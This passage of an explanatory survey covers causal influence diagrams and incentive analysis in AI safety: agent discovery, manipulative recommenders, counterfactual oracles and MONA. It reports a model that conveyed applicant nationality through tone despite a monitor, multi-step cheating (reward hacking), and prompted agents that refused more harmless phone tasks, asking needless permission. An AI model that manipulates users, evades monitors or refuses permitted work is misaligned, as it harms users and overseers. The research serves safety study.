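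The procedure finds two agents in the actor-critic system. It also finds an arrow from the state's mechanism to the critic's policy and another from the critic's policy to the actor's. Together, these arrows explain how the actor adapts to the state without an ICI on it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such systems need a new, multi-agent definition of an incentive.

### When the procedure fails

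Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group, separate from those of other agents.
- Agents respond optimally to every lasting change.
- They always break ties in the same way.
- Terminal arrows enter only the mechanisms of decisions.
- The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents.

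If a person and a robot share one utility, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, their groups are not separate, so the procedure merges them into a single agent. This would be a serious mistake if the designer wants to know whether the robot will manipulate the person. The procedure also misses an agent whose decision affects its own utility only through another agent's reaction.

The experiments may take a lot of compute, because for many AI systems each lasting change would mean another training run. Kenton and colleagues expect them to take little compute in simulated environments, but their own examples are thought experiments.

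The result also depends on whether the experimenter counts the process that created the system as part of it. A thermostat by itself is not an agent, because it would not adapt if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues say that a trained reinforcement learning policy is generally not an agent once its training has ended, while the training process is. This is less clear for language models, because their input can include information about a change. GPT-4, for example, gave different advice without any retraining once a user said that an ambulance was coming.

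### A missing link in the recommender

Mechanism variables also reveal a gap in the proposal to prevent manipulation by rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a frozen model of the user predicts. Kenton and colleagues point out that the proposal's success depends on how the company obtained the user model.

In the original recommender example, U = 2 + 3O − D and opinions follow the posts. Suppose the company fits its model to past records, in which users who saw polarising posts had become polarised and clicked 4 times, while the others clicked twice. The model predicts 4 clicks for polarising posts and 2 for ordinary ones, so the recommender polarises its users. Freezing the model does not prevent this, because the data already include the posts' effect on opinions. A model of how users would respond before the posts changed their opinions would predict 1 click for polarising posts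 and 2 for ordinary ones, so the recommender would show ordinary posts.

The same diagram describes both versions. With the model fitted to past records, there is a chain of mechanism arrows

how opinions respond to posts → how the model predicts clicks → the recommender's policy,

which an ordinary influence diagram leaves out. Everitt and colleagues did say that the predictions must exclude the influence of earlier posts, but nothing in their graph expresses this requirement. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the criteria for incentives are reliable only if no mechanism other than a policy has incoming arrows from other mechanisms. They think that this is often a reasonable assumption, but a designer has to check it separately.

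### Which variables to include

The procedure starts from a list of variables, and different lists can lead to different results. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
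| Thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

Whether a thermometer counts as a decision depends on whether the model includes its blueprint. If the temperature scale changed, the designer would draw a different blueprint and the factory would make a different thermometer. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism is the way the factory turns blueprints into thermometers, which a change of scale does not affect. Without the blueprint, the mechanism is which thermometer gets made, and because that depends on the scale, the thermometer counts as a decision.

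Kenton and colleagues regard each of these answers as reasonable in its context, because people speak of deciding on a blueprint and of deciding to make a certain kind of thermometer. They advise choosing variables that matter to the modeller and that somebody could measure and set independently, and doing the same for the mechanisms. This is good advice, but more than one set of variables can satisfy it.

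Carey objects that the procedure is still sensitive to which variables the modeller treats as mechanisms rather than ordinary variables. The two are easily mixed up. In a 2021 paper, Langlois and Everitt model a system whose actions people sometimes override, and they draw an arrow from the override to a node for the policy. A reader could take this to mean that the system sees each override before it acts. Kenton and colleagues instead draw an arrow from the override's mechanism to the policy's. The system can then learn during training how people override it, without knowing whether they will override its next action.

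Some conclusions are not arbitrary despite this sensitivity. Two modellers who include the robot, the door and the people can test whether the robot would stop locking the door if everybody had a key, even if they disagree about whether to call the robot, its training process or the company that trained it the agent. The test is probably more useful than the choice of label for predicting whether the next version will also lock people out.

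### What the agent believes about the world

The procedure also assumes that an agent understands its surroundings. Suppose the mouse has learned where the cheese usually is but does not know about the ice, so it does not respond to changes in the ice. Even if the experimenter arranges for the mouse always to end up on the right, it still heads for wherever the cheese usually is. The arrow Ũ → D̃ then fails the second test for a terminal arrow, and the procedure finds no agent, although the mouse is clearly trying to get the cheese.

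A diagram of the world, which determines ICIs, can therefore differ from a diagram of the agent's beliefs, which determines intent. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the example of a pizza-delivery drone whose map marks a motorway as the customer's address. The drone's goal is harmless, but it will put the pizza down in traffic. In a diagram of the world, this does not get the pizza to the customer. To explain why the drone does it, we need a diagram of the drone's beliefs, in which the motorway is the customer's address.

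Designers usually know more about the world than about a system's beliefs, so it would help to know when the diagram of the world and the diagram of the system's beliefs must agree. The 2024 theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which the proof about honest answers relied on, addresses this question.

### What a robust agent must know

An agent decides each day whether to take an umbrella. Air pressure affects both the rain and the needle of a barometer, and the agent sees only the needle. Pressure is low on one day in four. The probability of rain is 0.8 when pressure is low and 0.1 when pressure is high. Taking the umbrella is worth 0.6 in any weather, while going without is worth 1 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. The best policy is to take the umbrella only when the needle shows low pressure.

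An agent could learn this policy from the correlation between needle and rain, without knowing that the needle does not cause rain. But suppose someone sets the needle to low by hand and tells the agent. The probability of rain is then 0.275, the average over all days, so going without an umbrella is worth 0.725. An agent that still takes the umbrella loses 0.125. To do well both when the needle works and when someone has set it, the agent must distinguish what indicates rain from what causes it.

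The theorem covers an agent that faces many such changes. Each change either replaces the value of a variable with a function of that value, such as a constant, or hides some of the agent's observations. The agent learns which change is in force and then chooses a policy. Its *regret* is how far the expected utility of its policy falls below that of the best policy under that change. As Levine states the theorem, if the agent's regret is at most δ under every such change, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the variables that matter for its utility. The model's error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. When δ = 0, the choices determine the exact causal graph and joint distribution of all the variables upstream of the utility.

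The proof recovers the model by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an experimenter hides the barometer, sets the pressure to low with probability α, and otherwise makes the day dry. If r is the probability of rain under low pressure, going without an umbrella has expected utility 1 − αr. An optimal agent starts taking the umbrella when this falls below 0.6, the expected utility of taking it. If the agent switches at α = 0.5, then 1 − 0.5r = 0.6, so r = 0.8.

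A similar experiment with high pressure gives a probability of 0.1, so the agent acts as if pressure causes rain. If the experimenter sets the needle instead, the agent's choices imply a probability of 0.275 wherever it points, so the agent does not act as if the needle causes rain. An agent with a regret of up to 0.02 might switch anywhere between α = 0.475 and α = 0.525, and the experimenter could then conclude only that r is between about 0.76 and 0.84.

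### Limits of the theorem

The experimenter has to know the agent's utility function. An agent that puts the chance of rain at 0.8 and values the umbrella at 0.6 would switch at α = 0.5, but so would one that puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and values the umbrella at 0.7, so someone who saw only the switch could not tell them apart. Levine says that without further assumptions nobody can recover both a goal and a model from behaviour alone, because many combinations fit the same choices. This is a problem for safety research, where a system's goal is often the main unknown.

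The theorem also does not show how the agent represents its causal model, or whether it represents one at all. In principle, a huge table listing the best policy for every possible change would satisfy it. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes those where effects cancel exactly or options tie. The proof assumes that the experimenter can ask unlimited questions and learn the agent's exact policy each time. Levine lists a version with a limited number of samples as an open problem.

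The 2024 theorem assumes that the decision does not change the variables that feed into the utility, which is its most important restriction for questions about manipulation. The assumption holds when someone decides whether to take an umbrella, since that does not affect the weather, but it fails when a recommender shows polarising posts that affect people's opinions. The theorem therefore excludes the paths that create ICIs, and it cannot show that a recommender knows how its posts change people. Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan addressed this case in a 2025 paper. According to its title, robust agents learn causal models "even under mediation", that is, even when a decision works through other variables.

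Another result, by Richens, Everitt and David Abel (2025), covers agents that pursue many goals instead of facing many changes. If an agent can pursue a large enough family of multi-step goals, its policy determines the environment's transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. Levine reports that if the goals chain together n smaller goals, the error in each probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even for agents that usually fail. Halving the error therefore requires chains four times as long.

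Transition probabilities cover the effects of the agent's own actions, including actions that influence people, but they do not determine what would happen if somebody else intervened on one part of the environment, such as an opinion, and left the rest alone. The definition of an ICI depends on that kind of intervention.

### Planning for changes in the environment

Whereas the theorems about robust agents concern inferring a model from good behaviour, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (partially observable Markov decision processes), start from a causal model and ask how an agent can use it to behave well when its environment changes. Their example is a delivery rover that learned to operate in cities with mild weather. Elsewhere, friction or visibility may differ, and an ordinary planner could not work out which of them had changed.

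Ceriscioli and Mohan represent each possible change as an intervention on the model. The planner keeps a joint probability distribution over the current state and the change that has occurred, and updates it after each observation. For example, if the rover slides further than expected, the planner may raise both the probability that the rover is on a slope and the probability that the ground is slippery.

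They prove that this extra uncertainty preserves the structure that makes such problems manageable. The expected value of any fixed plan is an average over the possible states and changes, weighted by their probabilities, so it is linear in those probabilities. The value of the best plan is therefore the maximum of several linear functions, which standard algorithms can handle. Some other ways of representing an unknown change lose this property.

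We may still be unable to identify the change from observations. Suppose a fair coin starts to land heads three times in four. Somebody may be turning half of the tails into heads, or all of the tails into heads and half of the original heads into tails. Both give the same frequencies, as did the two models of the lawn.

Someone must also supply the planner's causal model and the set of possible changes, so the 2026 paper does not show that trained systems acquire either. Even if a researcher could extract a causal model from a trained system's choices, the model's variables might not match the ones people use. Levine describes work by John Wentworth and David Lorell on *natural latents*, which gives conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must have hidden variables that can be translated into each other. If those conditions do not hold, the researcher may be able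 to predict the system's choices accurately without knowing whether any variable in the model corresponds to a user's opinion.

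## What the graph leaves out

Two modellers can agree on every variable and arrow and still expect very different behaviour. Take the recommender again, with D = 1 for polarising posts and D = 0 for ordinary ones. The posts shape the user's opinion O, so that O = D, and the number of clicks is U = 2 + wO − D, where w is the number of extra clicks that a polarised opinion brings. Polarising posts get 1 + w clicks and ordinary posts get 2, so the system polarises its users if w = 3 but not if w = 0.003. Both cases have the same graph, which admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the opinion.

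Specifying the functions does not separate the two cases either, because an ICI requires only that two expectations differ. With w = 0.003, the system shows ordinary posts and gets 2 clicks. It would get 2.003 if the opinion took the value it would have had under polarising posts, so there is an ICI on the opinion even though the system never changes it. Carey counts it as one of the theory's main limitations that its criteria cover whether an incentive is present but not how strong it is. Reporting the size of the difference, which is 3 clicks in one case and 0.003 in the other, would address this, but it requires at least a rough estimate of the functions, which the graph was supposed to make unnecessary.

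### Signs on the arrows

In 1990, Michael Wellman introduced qualitative probabilistic networks, in which the modeller puts a sign on each arrow instead of specifying numerical probabilities. A plus on the arrow from X to Y means that a higher X never makes high values of Y less likely, whatever the values of Y's other parents. A minus means the reverse, and a question mark means that the direction is unknown or varies. We multiply the signs along a path to find its effect, and add the results to combine several paths. Adding a plus and a minus gives a question mark.

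| Clicks (with O = D) | Effect of polarising posts through the opinion | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3O + D | + × + = + | + | + |
| 2 + 3O − D | + × + = + | − | ? |
| 2 − O + 3D | + × − = − | + | ? |

When clicks are 2 + 3O + D, the signs alone show that polarising posts do at least as well as ordinary ones, and the same holds for every model with those signs. The unsigned graph does not support that prediction. When clicks are 2 + 3O − D, which posts do better depends on whether the opinion's effect outweighs the direct one, so we need the sizes of the effects as well as their signs. The signs are still useful there because they show that the system gains from a polarised opinion, whereas it loses from one when clicks are 2 − O + 3D. The ICI does not distinguish these last two models because it is present in both.

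Wellman also gave signs to pairs of parents. Two parents have positive synergy if raising one increases the effect of the other. If an observation and a decision have positive synergy in the utility, some optimal policy never lowers the decision when the observation rises. Both of the earlier coin problems, U = 2D + WD and U = D(2W − 1), have positive synergy. The best policy is to always choose 1 in the first problem and to copy the coin in the second, and neither policy lowers D when W rises. Only the second policy uses the coin, so we cannot tell from the signs whether observing the coin helps.

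### How often an admitted incentive is present

When a graph admits an incentive, a designer will want to know whether the incentive is rare or typical among models with that graph. Meek's *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (1995) answers the analogous question for dependence between variables. It proves that variables that are not d-separated in a graph are dependent in almost all models with that graph.

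To see why in the lawn example, let q be the probability that the sprinkler is on, a the probability of healthy grass with the sprinkler on, and b the probability with it off. The covariance of sprinkler and grass is q(1 − q)(a − b), so if q is strictly between 0 and 1, the two are independent only when a = b. The possible pairs (a, b) fill a square, and the pairs with a = b form its diagonal, which has no area. Meek shows that every independence the graph does not guarantee requires the probabilities to satisfy a polynomial equation of this kind, and that the solutions have zero volume among the possible probabilities. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) extends the idea to networks whose distributions have no fixed parametric form. An arbitrarily small change to a model can remove any accidental independence, and if a model has none, sufficiently small changes will not create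 one.

In 2019 Everitt and colleagues suggested that Meek's result could probably be adapted to incentives, but they did not prove it. For material observations, the direct analogue is false. Suppose the four payoffs in the coin problem are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. For each result of the coin, the best decision is then equally likely to be 0 or 1. The coin is material only if the two best decisions differ, which has a probability of one half. With ten possible decisions instead of two, the probability is nine tenths. When the coin is not material, a small change to the payoffs may not make it so. For example, if U = 2D + WD, D = 1 remains the best choice whatever the coin shows after any small change to the payoffs.

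An analogue for ICIs is more plausible. In the recommender's graph, the difference that defines the ICI equals the change in the probability of a polarised opinion times the change in expected clicks that such an opinion brings. It is zero only if one of these factors is exactly zero.

Randomly chosen probabilities are a poor guide to designed systems, though. Mr Jones waters his lawn only when it is dry, so his grass is always green whether or not it rains, even though his graph has rain affecting grass. Random probabilities would almost never cancel the effect of rain exactly, but his choice of when to water does. Similarly, the system that makes two backups has no ICI on either one, because each would be enough without the other. Such an exact tie would be very unlikely in a random model, but people make backups to achieve it. Meek warns that near-independence is the practical difficulty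 in learning a graph from data. An incentive can likewise be present in almost every model but negligible in many of them.

### Systems that are not optimal

The criteria describe policies that maximise expected utility exactly. Everitt and colleagues concede that exact maximisation is almost always unrealistic, but defend it as a limit that systems approach as they become more intelligent.

For material observations, we can relax the assumption of optimality if we know the strength of the incentive. Suppose that removing the link from an observation W lowers the best attainable expected utility by v. Any policy that ignores W then falls at least v short of the optimum, so a system that falls short by less than v must use W. In the problem with U = D(2W − 1), v and the optimum are both 0.5, so any system whose average utility is above 0 must use the coin W. A strong incentive therefore lets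 us predict the behaviour of mediocre systems too, while one with v = 0.003 lets us predict only the behaviour of nearly perfect ones.

An influence diagram includes the rewards used in training but not the tendencies a model starts with, which may keep it far from the optimal policy. In the loan task from the work on MONA, the short-sighted training method, a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so training rewarded such mentions. The best policy was then to state the nationality openly, but the model with ordinary training still left it out and conveyed it through the tone of the summary, as before. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began, which limited what it tried.

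They also warn that a model trained with MONA may have acquired a "character" elsewhere in its training that leads it to cheat even when MONA gives it no incentive to. Such a model could be good at pursuing a goal that is not in the diagram. The strength calculation does not cover that goal, because v measures a loss in the utility that the designer put in the diagram.

### Arrows that depend on events

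A graph has the same arrows whatever happens. *Counterfactual oracles*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2017, show why this can be awkward. An oracle is a system that only answers questions, such as what a share will cost next week. Any predictor rewarded for forecasts that people act on has a reason to influence the outcome, in this case the market. Armstrong's remedy is to toss a coin after submitting each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is 0. On tails, nobody reads it, and the system later earns 1 if it was right or −1 if it was wrong.

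Everitt and colleagues draw one diagram for each result of the coin. The heads diagram has no arrow into the reward, and the tails diagram has no arrow from the answer to the market. Neither contains a path from the answer through the market to the reward, so there is no ICI on the market. If a modeller instead draws a single diagram with the coin as a variable, it needs both arrows, because the answer affects the market on some tosses and the market affects the reward on others. The arrows then form a complete path, so the criterion no longer rules out the ICI, even though the whole path is never active on any one toss.

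Separate diagrams work well for one coin, but they soon become unmanageable when many events can change the arrows. *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (Genewein, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) uses a tree instead. Each node is a possible state of the process, and the branches show what can happen next and with what probability. In one example, Y affects Z on one branch and Z affects Y on another. No causal Bayesian network can represent this, because the arrows would form a cycle.

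Suppose Ana and Ben each vote yes or no in a meeting, and a fair coin decides who speaks first. The first speaker is equally likely to vote either way, and the other agrees 90% of the time. Someone who hears Ana vote yes can be 90% sure that Ben votes yes too. If somebody bribes Ana to vote yes, Ben votes yes with probability 0.9 when she speaks first, but only 0.5 when she speaks second, because he has already voted. Overall, he votes yes with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. A graph with an arrow from Ana to Ben would give 0.9, and one with the arrow reversed would give 0.5.

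To calculate the effect of the bribe, the algorithm finds every point in the tree where the next step could make Ana vote no. It removes those steps, rescales the probabilities of the remaining ones and leaves everything earlier unchanged. It can also bring about an event by changing different variables on different branches, which an ordinary intervention on a variable cannot do.

Trees lack most of what makes graphs convenient. A tree can be as large as the full probability table that a sparse network avoids. Independences are not visible in a tree, so there is no d-separation test to build criteria on. Genewein and colleagues did not give rules for deciding when observational data can identify an effect, which they left for later work. Their algorithms require every variable to have a value on every branch, so if a user leaves the site after one post, the modeller still has to enter something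 like "no response" for the next one. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues listed incentives in decision trees and game trees as an open topic.

Trees also treat counterfactuals differently from structural causal models. Suppose the sprinkler was on and the grass is healthy, and we ask whether the grass would have been healthy with the sprinkler on. In a structural causal model the probability is 1, because the noise stays the same. In a tree where the sprinkler comes first and chance then determines the grass, the algorithm redraws everything after the intervention, so the probability is 0.9. To get 1 from a tree, a modeller has to put the noise at the start. Both conventions are coherent, and no observation of the lawn could show which is right.

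### Comparisons between incompatible worlds

The definitions of incentives have the same difficulty. An instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the user's opinion depends on how many clicks polarising posts would get from users who held the opinions that ordinary posts would have produced. This number cannot be observed directly, because nobody can show the same user only polarising posts and also only ordinary ones. Carey concedes that response incentives, ICIs and impact incentives all involve such comparisons, and that they sometimes cannot be calculated from data, even in principle.

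In some cases, experiments cannot even show whether an ICI is present. Suppose that polarising posts move every opinion to 1, while ordinary posts leave opinions evenly divided between 0 and 1. Nobody clicks on ordinary posts. A user clicks once on polarising posts if their opinion matches a private taste, which is also 0 or 1 with equal probability, and otherwise does not click. Two models of the users are possible:

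| | Taste is unrelated to the opinion under ordinary posts | Taste equals the opinion under ordinary posts |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks with ordinary posts | 0 | 0 |
| Clicks with polarising posts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clicks with polarising posts and opinion set to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clicks with polarising posts and opinion set to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clicks with polarising posts and the opinion ordinary posts would have produced | 0.5 | 1 |
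| ICI on the opinion | no | yes |

An experimenter who can set the posts and the opinion gets the same results in both models, because no experiment on those two variables can test the row in which the models differ. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) assumes independent noise terms, which excludes the model with the ICI unless the modeller adds taste as a variable that affects both opinions and clicks. Other causal diagrams mark a hidden common cause with a double-headed arrow, as *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) explains. The company might discover the connection if it had recorded its users' earlier opinions, but it could never rule out other hidden traits that affect both opinions and clicks.

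This matters mainly for measuring incentives that the graph allows, since an incentive it rules out doesn't need to be measured. Carey suggests that researchers could either assume independence or find definitions that are easier to test. One such definition is the behavioural version of intent, in which an experimenter guarantees an outcome and lets the system adapt.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, rely on four assumptions to estimate what users would have preferred without the recommender's influence. They use those preferences to judge the items the recommender shows.

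- A user's "natural" preferences are those the user would develop with a recommender that chooses at random. This stands in for an ideal user who can see all the content and direct their own development.
- The company knows how preferences lead to choices. In the experiments, the probability of choosing an item rises exponentially with how well it matches the user's current preferences.
- Records of past recommendations and choices exist, preferably from many different recommenders.
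- What a neural network learns about changing preferences from those records also holds for recommenders that users have never met.

The network predicts each user's next choice by first estimating their preferences. Carroll and colleagues then use it to simulate how preferences would develop under a new system, or under random recommendations. They tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. A recommender trained for engagement with reinforcement learning scored 7.49 for engagement on average over a series of recommendations, but the same items scored −1.09 when judged by the users' natural preferences. A version that also took initial and natural preferences into account scored 5.28 for engagement and 4.57 by natural preferences.

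Carroll and colleagues got the same ranking of the two systems when they used the network's estimates instead of the true preferences, but some estimates were far off. The engagement-seeking system's estimated score on the natural measure was 2.05, while its true score was −1.09. The choice of baseline is also debatable, because even random recommendations changed preferences in the simulation that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt used for path-specific objectives. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that real users may not have fixed preferences to estimate.

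### Agents inside the world they model

In an influence diagram, the policy comes from outside the model, whereas a real system is a program running on a computer in the same world as everything else in the diagram. Suppose a chess program can give up a little reward for a faster processor. An optimal policy already contains the best move for every position, so the processor has no value in the usual diagram, though the real program might gain a great deal from it. Acquiring computing power is a standard example of an instrumental goal, but a diagram that assumes an optimal policy can't show why a program would pursue it unless the modeller adds the limits of the program's reasoning.

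A graph can also mislead when two decisions depend on the same calculation. Suppose two copies of one program each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. A diagram with two decision nodes and no arrow between them holds the other copy's choice fixed, so defecting always earns 1 more. But identical programs with identical inputs make the same choice, so the copies can only earn 2 each or 1 each. If the modeller instead draws the program's output as a single decision with arrows to both actions, cooperating is best.

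Everitt and colleagues observe that causal influence diagrams in effect assume causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its decision causes. They suggest that agents that reason in other ways might need a different theory of incentives. The diagram can be redrawn so that exact copies of a program share one decision node, but it is unclear what the shared node would be for two programs that are only similar.

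The independence rules fail here as well. The code is a common cause of the two copies' choices, so d-separation implies that the choices are independent for anyone who knows the code. Yet someone who has read the code but not worked out its result would learn a lot about one copy by watching the other. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this person's uncertainty, because it assumes that anyone who knows the code also knows everything that follows from it.

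*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) addresses a narrower version of the problem, in which variables determine one another exactly. Causal graphs work best when all the variables are at the same level of detail. Suppose the variables are a temperature in Celsius, the same temperature in Fahrenheit and the reading of a noisy thermometer. Neither scale causes the other, so an arrow between them could point either way. If the modeller draws arrows from Celsius to Fahrenheit and to the thermometer reading, d-separation also misses an independence. Someone who knows the Fahrenheit value already knows the Celsius value, so the reading gives them no further information about it, but the direct arrow from Celsius to the reading keeps the two d-connected.

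A factored space model describes each possible world as a combination of independent factors, like the results of several dice, and has no arrows. Every variable is a function of those factors, and its *history* is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Both temperature scales have the same history, a single factor for the actual temperature, while the thermometer's history also includes a factor for its error. Two variables are *structurally independent* if their histories do not overlap, and a corresponding rule covers independence given a third variable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent.

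In the lawn example with fair-coin noise, the sprinkler and the grass are statistically independent. They are not structurally independent, because the sprinkler's own coin belongs to both histories, and a slight bias in the noise would make them statistically dependent. Structural independence gives factored spaces a counterpart to d-separation that also handles exact relationships. Factored spaces are an alternative to causal graphs but not yet to influence diagrams, for which they would also need decisions, utilities and criteria for incentives. They also don't help a reader who knows the code but not its output, since the factors determine both.

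### Why few experiments use the theory

In 2024 Carey judged applying the theory to safe AI design a partial success. He noted that only a handful of experiments had used it, partly because training a recommender with a path-specific objective requires either the system's own causal model of how it manipulates people or data on how preferences develop naturally. Most leading systems do not contain an explicit causal model, and user data are expensive. The theorem by Richens and Everitt suggests that a sufficiently robust agent must have learned such a model, but real systems are not robust to every change, and any causal model they have learned is spread over millions of numerical weights. Another reason is that a safer design may perform worse. Carey recommends starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, rather than developing the concepts first and looking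 for applications later.

MONA (2025) fits that advice and avoids the main obstacle he described. Farquhar and colleagues started from the problem of cheating over several steps and used the criterion for ICIs to analyse it. They didn't need the model's beliefs or data on natural behaviour, because the path they cut was part of the training procedure. Carey's point about performance still applies.

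*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses causal influence diagrams without the theory. Before a language model runs code or operates a phone, it draws a diagram of its task using functions from PyCID, and a program checks the diagram for cycles and disconnected parts. The diagram is then added to the prompt as text, with an instruction to consider the consequences of each action. The model may revise the diagram as it works.

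On 4,050 tests with harmful code, GPT-4o refused 18% of the time with a basic prompt, 31% with an existing safety prompt and 47% with a diagram. Attacks succeeded 70%, 54% and 42% of the time, respectively. With the diagram, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed up to 14% fewer harmless phone tasks than with the other prompts, mostly because they asked for permission before reading text messages. Hahm and colleagues do not apply the graphical criteria, and the checking program cannot check whether an arrow is correct. The improvement may come from prompting the model to think about consequences, which a plain list of risks might also do. They tested only models from 2024.

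These two projects suggest that Carey's assessment still largely holds, but that the obstacles are smaller when the designer builds the relevant part of the graph. The engineers who run a counterfactual oracle can make sure that nobody reads the answers that earn a reward, even though they can't write down how a forecast moves a share price. In MONA, the designers decide which rewards can affect which step of training. A graph is the right tool in cases like these, where people know the structure but not the functions. If they also know the functions, as in a simulator, they can calculate the incentive and its strength directly. If they do not know the structure, they need experiments before they can use a graph to prove anything.

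Bareinboim and colleagues point out that a modeller can construct a causal diagram from a coarse, qualitative understanding of a system. When the structure is uncertain, Everitt and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis for several graphs. The arrows into the utility node may need separate thought. In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) proposes the rule that a variable's direct effects should account for its value, except where its own causes also matter. For example, once we know whether a patient has recovered and whether they have had a bad reaction, a risk factor for side-effects no longer matters to the value of an antibiotic. Vassend turns the rule into an algorithm for constructing influence diagrams.

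The algorithm works only if the modeller has included every shared effect of the variables. Someone who assigns separate values to orange juice and a medicine will misjudge the combination if the two react badly and the diagram has no node for the reaction. A recommender's designers face the same risk if they leave out an effect of the posts that users care about, and no criterion applied to the finished graph will reveal the omission.
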